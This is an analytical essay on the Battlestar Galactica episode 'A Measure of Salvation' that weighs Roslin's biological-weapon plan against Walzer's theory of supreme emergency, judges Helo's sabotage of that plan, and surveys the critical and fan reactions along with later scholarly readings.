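The essay's main defence of the virus draws on the work of Michael Walzer, a political philosopher who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer thought soldiers must normally follow the rules of war even when breaking them would help, but he made an exception for what he called, following Churchill, a supreme emergency. His example was Britain in 1940 and 1941, when it faced a Nazi victory and had almost no way to hit back except by bombing German cities. He thought this might have excused the bombing for a while, but not after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Britain had other ways to fight.

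Lawyers, Guns & Money applies the idea of a supreme emergency, in which people may break the rules of war only if they face an immediate threat to their existence, have no permissible way to resist it, and can expect the forbidden method to work. It argues that the Colonies come close to such an emergency and that the biological weapon "could probably be justified", but it rules out murdering prisoners because that would hardly affect the Cylons' ability to wage war.

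He doesn't mention that this weapon works by killing prisoners. He objects to killing them because it achieves nothing, which would no longer be true if their deaths spread a plague. His view is therefore consistent, but it gives the prisoners very little protection. Shooting five sick people in a cell meets the three conditions if the weapon does, and both are wrong if it doesn't.

The danger was certainly grave enough, but it was less clearly immediate. The Cylons were hunting for Earth and might have caught the fleet at any time, but they weren't attacking when Roslin made her decision. The Galactica had to go to a Cylon supply line and wait for them to arrive. According to the essay, the Cylons had also moderated their aim from annihilating humanity to dominating it, which was horrible but short of extinction.

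It is also doubtful that the humans had no alternative, since the Cylons had once offered to leave them alone. Green recounts how, in *Lay Down Your Burdens*, a Cavil told Adama and Roslin that his people had had a change of heart, were leaving Caprica and would no longer pursue the fleet. Roslin was sceptical. The Cylons did leave Caprica, breaking off an attack on a human rescue party, and left the fleet in peace for about a year. Then they detected traces of a nuclear explosion, followed them to New Caprica and occupied it.

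Roslin could reasonably say that she had tried trusting the Cylons and that thousands of her people had ended up under occupation. Even before that, as Fey and colleagues recall, the two sides were supposed to meet every year after the first war, but for decades the Cylons sent nobody. A new promise from them would have been worth little by itself. But the offer does show that a majority of Cylons could decide to stop hunting humans, and the humans now had two things to bargain with, a disease that terrified the Cylons and a treatment that kept its victims alive. The humans didn't try to bargain with either, though they might have got nothing in return.

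The plan is weakest on the last condition, because the disease was unlikely to spread beyond a few Cylon ships. Walzer accepted that leaders in a supreme emergency may have to gamble, so a plan with little chance of success isn't automatically forbidden. But the less likely the plan was to save the fleet, the more it looked like an ordinary killing of prisoners, which the essay condemns.

The three conditions also leave out a difference in aim. The British bombed German cities to stop Germany from winning, and did not need every German to die. Roslin's plan treats the death of every Cylon as the goal. Someone could accept that Walzer's exception covers terrible ways of winning a war and still think it does not cover extermination.

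### Why nuclear weapons cause less trouble

It is odd that the humans argue about using the virus, because they use nuclear weapons with little hesitation. Fey and colleagues count at least 20 episodes after the opening attack in which nuclear weapons play a role. When characters decide against using them, they do so for practical reasons, such as the fear of damaging something valuable. Helo's resistance to the virus is the only case the researchers found in the series of moral qualms about a weapon of mass destruction.

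They explain this by comparison with the real world, where the horror of radiation, the treaties and institutions that condemn the bomb, and some sympathy for the people it would kill hold back the use of nuclear weapons. The series removes all three restraints. Its nuclear weapons kill enormous numbers of people at once but rarely make the survivors sick, humans and Cylons share no body of law, and each side thinks the other is evil.

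The explanation also helps show why the virus is different. The boarding party sees what the disease does to its victims, but nobody on the Galactica sees the crew of a Cylon ship when a warhead hits it. The Colonies seem to have had a rule about biological weapons, since only the president can authorise them, while a commander can apparently fire a nuclear missile on his own authority. The officer who objects most strongly is also married to a Cylon.

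## Was Helo right to sabotage the plan, and how was the episode received?

Helo is filling in for Tigh as the Galactica's second-in-command when he sabotages the plan. His position answers Berriman's complaint that a "grunt" had no business in the room when Roslin approved the plan, but it also makes the sabotage more serious. According to Battlestar Wiki, Helo acts after the Galactica has jumped to the Cylon supply line and launched its fighters. He pulls a plug out of an environmental control box, and the five prisoners suffocate.

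### Killing the prisoners

In Helo's defence, Lee's squad was about to execute all five prisoners anyway, and Helo believed that killing them first would save every other Cylon. The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a famous case like this, in which a captain is going to shoot twenty villagers but will let nineteen go if a traveller called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but he objected to moral theories that made this look obvious, as if it hardly mattered who did the killing.

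But resurrection makes his position worse than Jim's. Lee meant to kill the prisoners where their minds could reach new bodies, and Helo made sure they died where no ship could receive them. If the disease had gone with them, they would have woken up sick and died again, so Helo took little from them. But if the Cylons were wrong about the disease, which is quite possible, the prisoners would have woken up healthy and among friends. In that case Helo prevented no genocide and killed five people who would otherwise have lived.

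Blaming him for this would be unfair, because everyone on the ship seems to have believed that the disease would spread. Still, the reviewers who call Helo a hero say little about the people he killed. When the boarding party found them, they were saying a prayer that Cylons use only when they don't expect to be resurrected, according to The Federalist's 2018 recap series, *Revisiting Battlestar Galactica*.

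Helo might have been able to stop the attack without killing anyone, by damaging the ship's engines or telling the civilian fleet what Roslin was planning. The attack relied on the prisoners, so Roslin could have ordered another attempt as long as they lived. But she could probably have done so even after their deaths, because Cottle still had samples of the virus.

### One officer against a president

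The Rome Statute treats any order to commit genocide as manifestly unlawful, so soldiers can't excuse themselves by saying they were following orders. If the Cylons are people, Helo was at least entitled to refuse. But refusing would only have kept him out of the killing. Lee and his squad were willing to do it, so Helo had to interfere to save the Cylons.

The case against Helo is that 41,000 people would have to live with the result, and he asked none of them. He also thought the plan would work, so he believed he was giving up the best chance humanity would ever have of being safe. He was also married to a Cylon. Jammer's Reviews adds that nobody can run a warship if its officers defy the chain of command, as Adama had insisted in the previous episode.

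Roslin hadn't asked the fleet's 41,000 people either, though presidents often make dangerous decisions for their people. But her office didn't give her the right to decide whether another people should exist. Those who say Helo had no right to make such a decision alone are assuming that Roslin had that right. Helo's choice was also easier to reverse. If he was wrong, Roslin could try again with the samples, provided the fleet survived long enough, but nobody could bring back the Cylons.

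This defence would be dangerous if it rested only on Helo's sincerity. Felix Gaeta, the officer who takes over Helo's post during the attack, leads a mutiny in the fourth season because he believes that Adama's alliance with a group of rebel Cylons will ruin the human race. Gaeta is as sincere as Helo and also thinks he is saving people from a terrible order, but Adama has him shot. If Helo deserves better, it is because he was preventing an extermination, while Gaeta was trying to prevent an alliance. The defence therefore works only if Helo was right about what the Cylons are.

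Helo's secrecy is harder to defend. He couldn't announce the sabotage beforehand, but he could have told the bridge as soon as the prisoners were dead. The Galactica might then have left before the Cylon fleet arrived, or at least spared its pilots some of the fighting for a plan that could no longer work. He doesn't confess afterwards either. He expects somebody to come for him or Athena, and although nobody does, Roslin sees at once that one of them is probably responsible. Athena had kept her oath even though doing so was terrible for her, and his silence left her under suspicion of breaking it.

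Helo was right to stop the plan, but he should have turned himself in. People who break the law for reasons of conscience often do so, partly to show that they don't think they are above it.

### From Athena to Helo

In an early version, Athena shot the prisoners. Moore dropped this because he wanted her to stay loyal. In the commentary transcribed by Battlestar Wiki, he says she can never turn on Adama after letting her whole race go to its death to keep her word.

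The change altered the moral question as well as the plot. Athena would have been defending her own people from extermination, and few would say that the intended victims of a genocide must wait for someone else to object. Yet many in the fleet would have seen her act as proof that no Cylon could be trusted. Helo has less right to act on the Cylons' behalf, but he is harder to dismiss as an enemy agent. His objection also has to rest more on principle, because his wife is immune and the plan wouldn't kill her.

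Helo's method also matters, because suffocation can pass for a fault in the air supply, which is how Adama reports the deaths to Roslin. Adama would have found it much harder to let the matter drop if the five Cylons had been shot.

Moore also cut the one scene in which Helo publicly refuses to take part. Adama is explaining the plan to the pilots in the ready room when Helo asks, "Permission to be relieved, sir?" Adama lets him go. Moore thought the scene played poorly and gave away what was coming. He admits that without it, viewers may fairly wonder why Adama doesn't notice that his second-in-command is missing from the control room during a battle. In the finished episode, Helo argues in private, loses, and disappears until he is at the control box.

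### Why Adama lets the matter rest

Moore half remembers that the script also had lines in which Roslin wanted to find and punish the culprit. He thought this "harsh and unnecessary", since the audience would understand Helo's motives by then. "I don't think you wanna see him thrown in the brig," he says. Moore says that Adama has a good idea who did it but knows in his heart that the plan was wrong.

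This explains Adama's mercy without quite justifying it. He had serious misgivings about the plan, told himself the decision belonged to the president, and gave the order to execute the prisoners. Then he was glad somebody had disobeyed. Adama should have refused the order if officers ought to refuse it, and charged Helo if they had to obey it. Instead he got the outcome he wanted without defying Roslin or punishing his friend. Battlestar Wiki's page on the episode puts this down to his loyalty to his crew and his need to keep his conscience clear, which it calls both his greatest virtues and his worst flaws.

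He may have had a better reason, though nobody gives it in the episode. At a court martial, Helo would have said that he was preventing a genocide, and the court would have had to consider whether Roslin had ordered one. The whole fleet would have heard about the plan. A trial might have hurt Roslin's government, but it would have been fairer than letting the two people who had approved the attack settle the question in private.

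### What the critics thought

Most of the critics who disliked the episode objected to this ending. In Slant Magazine, Emily St. James called the story an "up-and-back", television writers' slang for a plot that heads towards a major change and then retreats from it. She admired the first argument over the virus, but thought the episode then more or less accepted Roslin's view and left viewers to wonder only how the Cylons would escape. She found it unconvincing that Helo could turn a winnable war back into an unwinnable one without "so much as a slap on the wrist", and thought the series habitually let soldiers off when they disobeyed orders for good reasons.

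Dan Hartland, reviewing the third season in Strange Horizons, described the writers' policy as "strike the pose, dodge the bullet." He also complained that Lee had turned into a Cylon-hater just when the plot needed one. Moore's commentary partly supports him. The writers had meant Lee to leave the pilots, train as a Marine and become harder, but they kept dropping those scenes from earlier episodes, so viewers saw the change in Lee without having seen his training.

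Abigail Nussbaum went further in the same magazine, calling the two-part story a "shabby, soulless reenactment" of the one about Admiral Cain, "right down to the copout ending". In the earlier story, Adama and Roslin plan to have Cain assassinated, but an escaped Cylon kills her first, so they never have to live with having done it. The stories are similar, but Nussbaum is a little unfair to the later one. Adama calls off Cain's assassination before the Cylon gets to her, whereas he gives the order to exterminate the Cylons, and only Helo's sabotage prevents Lee from carrying it out. The writers spare Adama and Roslin the consequences, but still have them choose genocide.

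Jammer recommended the episode for roughly that reason. He shared the complaint that Helo escaped punishment and had many objections to the science, but thought the writers had asked a hard question and given both sides convincing arguments. He found Helo right in substance, though at times something of a "Cylon apologist". Berriman's short review in *SFX* was more sceptical. Besides objecting to the virus, he wanted somebody to decide whether Roslin was "a liberal or a fascist". Her ruthlessness was hardly new, though, since she had thrown Leoben out of an airlock two seasons earlier.

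Billie Doux of Doux Reviews gave the episode four stars and thought Helo showed "immense courage" in doing something that could have got him executed, but she left open whether he was a hero or a traitor. Mark Oshiro, who was blogging about the series at Mark Watches (2011) as he saw it for the first time, called Helo the fleet's moral centre. He conceded that Roslin's plan made sense as a tactic, but sided with Helo because Athena had made a choice of her own and because killing all the Cylons would end any chance of finding others like her.

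The episode had a Nielsen rating of 1.5, so roughly 1.5 per cent of the households Nielsen was counting watched it. The series was already struggling that autumn. According to a recap in The Federalist, "Exodus", the two-part story that ended the occupation of New Caprica a few weeks earlier, drew some of the show's lowest ratings. The recap suggests that parallels with the war in Iraq had put some viewers off.

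### How viewers divided

The 62 comments under Jammer's review, posted over more than ten years, are much angrier than the review. More commenters condemn Helo than defend him, but they may not represent viewers in general, since people who comment usually have strong feelings and a few posted many times. Commenters on both sides take their positions further than the characters do.

Jan, an early commenter, thought that *not* destroying the Cylons would be immoral, because they had killed billions and there was no other way to win a war against people who come back from the dead. Another commenter, Michael, had been fond of Helo until this episode, but wrote that Helo was now dead to him. He was still furious when he watched it again later, and commented that being "the bigger man" accomplishes nothing if nobody is left to admire you for it.

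Nic, on the other side, pointed out that the Cylons decide by vote, so some of them may have opposed the attack on the Colonies. Nick P. replied that the crew didn't know how the Cylons voted. This is a fair answer to the charge that Roslin knowingly condemned dissenters, but if she didn't know who had supported the attack, she had no grounds for holding every Cylon responsible.

Nic then asked whether Japan would have been justified in wiping out the population of the United States in retaliation for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nick P. answered, "YES." His answer was consistent, and it shows how much the principle of repaying extermination with extermination permits when applied to anyone other than Cylons. Nic also went too far, saying that it is immoral to kill even one person to save one's own life. The case for Helo doesn't need so strict a rule, and Helo was a soldier who fought Cylons.

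Josiah had always defended Helo, but changed his mind after reading the other comments. He reasoned that viewers know Cylons have feelings because they have watched them in private, whereas the humans on the ship have only seen them attack. This is a good reason to judge Roslin less harshly, but a weaker argument against Helo, who had lived with a Cylon and knew as much about her as any viewer did. JR made a similar point in arguing that Athena proved Cylons could live in peace with humans and that Helo knew it better than anyone.

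A commenter at Doux Reviews took the unusual position that Roslin's plan was clearly right but that Helo shouldn't be blamed for sabotaging it. They doubted that using the virus would have torn anyone's soul. They saw a greater danger to the humans' souls in letting civilians come to harm in bombings on New Caprica and then executing collaborators.

### Did later events prove Helo right?

The sabotage does little harm to Helo's career. Seven episodes later, in "The Woman King", he is looking after refugees aboard the Galactica and suspects that a doctor is murdering patients from Sagittaron, a poor and despised colony. Adama calls the accusation unfounded, and Tigh, who is back at work, doesn't want to hear it. Helo turns out to be right again. One commenter at Mark Watches said the writers had planned a subplot in which Helo got all the worst jobs as punishment for killing the prisoners,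 and that this episode was left over from it. The commenter gave no source, but such a subplot would explain why an officer who was recently second-in-command is running a refugee camp. Another commenter complained that everyone else had to behave like a bigot so that Helo could be the hero. If so, the episode has the same fault that critics found in "A Measure of Salvation", where the writers side with Helo without making him face any consequences.

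Helo's supporters can also point to the fourth season, in which the humans and the rebel Cylons together destroy the Resurrection Hub, so that no Cylon can download into a new body. This removes the advantage that made the Cylons so hard to beat, and it doesn't require exterminating them. The alliance was always uneasy, and The Federalist recounts that D'Anna, one of the Cylon leaders, was preparing a nuclear attack before the two sides agreed to travel to Earth together. But it held, and a commenter called Alex argued under Jammer's review that the humans would have been lost without it, since they needed Cylon help to find a home and Cylon technology to keep the Galactica from falling apart.

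Another commenter, Silly, replied that the writers were making it up as they went along and hadn't yet decided who the last hidden Cylons were. In any case, Helo couldn't have foreseen any of this, so the happy ending doesn't make his decision better, just as the fleet's destruction a week later wouldn't have made it worse. He also can't be credited with protecting his daughter, Hera, because he didn't know she was alive and in Cylon hands, though he would have cared about that more than any other fact. She was immune to the virus, but nearly everyone looking after her was not, so a successful attack might have left a small child on a ship full of corpses.

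Helo did tell Roslin that Athena had made a choice and that there might be other Cylons like her, and later there were a great many. This counts somewhat in his favor, because it was part of his reasoning at the time. But the writers invented these rebels, and they had practical reasons to keep the Cylons alive. As St. James pointed out, wiping them out would also have ended the show. The alliance with the rebels is better evidence of what Moore and his colleagues came to believe about their characters than of what would happen if somebody spared an enemy like this.

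### Later readings

The Federalist's recap of the episode calls it the kind that drew people to the series "as an exploration of post-9/11 anxieties", and traces the idea of germs defeating an invader back to *The War of the Worlds*. In H. G. Wells's novel, however, the Martians catch their fatal disease by accident, and no human has to decide whether to give it to them. Viewers also made the comparison with terrorism, including Michael, who thought the free world faced the same type of threat. Moore didn't want the parallel to be exact. When the series won a Peabody Award, he said that people often asked him who represented Bush or al-Qaeda, and that the show was about "all of those things and about none of them". Maureen Ryan quotes the speech in *Praise the Lords of Kobol*, a 2026 post on her blog, Something Mo.

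Scholars writing about genocide in the series have considered the Cylons' crime as well as the humans' plan. The subtitle of a Routledge chapter, *'And they have a plan'* (2013), includes the phrase "the hyperreal genocide". "Hyperreal" is a term associated with the philosopher Jean Baudrillard for images that come to seem more real than what they depict. In *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica*, an article in the *SFRA Review*, Lamarche (2025) argues that the Cylons could justify destroying humanity because their religion divided the world into absolute good and evil, and warns against building artificial intelligence on any such code. Lamarche also claims that they later decided "entirely without remorse" that the genocide had been a mistake. That is too harsh on the Cylons who did show remorse, but it usefully corrects Helo's generous account of New Caprica as an attempt to live together. Absolute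 principles can also restrain people, though. Helo says he is talking about right and wrong and refuses to weigh genocide against its benefits, whereas Roslin is willing to weigh them and orders it.

Khawla Nakua discovered the series through this episode when she was eleven. In *I Have Watched Battlestar Galactica Every Year for Nineteen Years* (2025), an essay for *The Walrus*, she compares the angry reaction to Helo's use of the word "genocide" with the reaction to people who used it about Gaza. She also compares Lee's description of the Cylons as "things, dangerous things" with a statement by Yoav Gallant, then Israel's defence minister, that his country was fighting "animals". Israel rejects the charge of genocide, and the comparison can't settle whether the charge is true. Nakua's point about language is stronger, because Lee answers Helo by denying that the victims are people, not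 by arguing that the plan falls short of genocide, and so has no need to discuss how many of them will die.

The series returned to American streaming services in May 2026, and Salon's *"Battlestar Galactica" had Cylons — We have AI* (2026) welcomed it as a parable about relying too much on machines. That October, on the twentieth anniversary of the third season's premiere, Ryan (2026) published a 2006 interview with Moore about New Caprica in *Battlestar Galactica Rewind*. The episodes she says she can rewatch endlessly include the first five of that season; "A Measure of Salvation" is the seventh. Her book about the series, due in 2028, will draw on new interviews with Michael Angeli, who wrote the episode, and Tahmoh Penikett, who played Helo.
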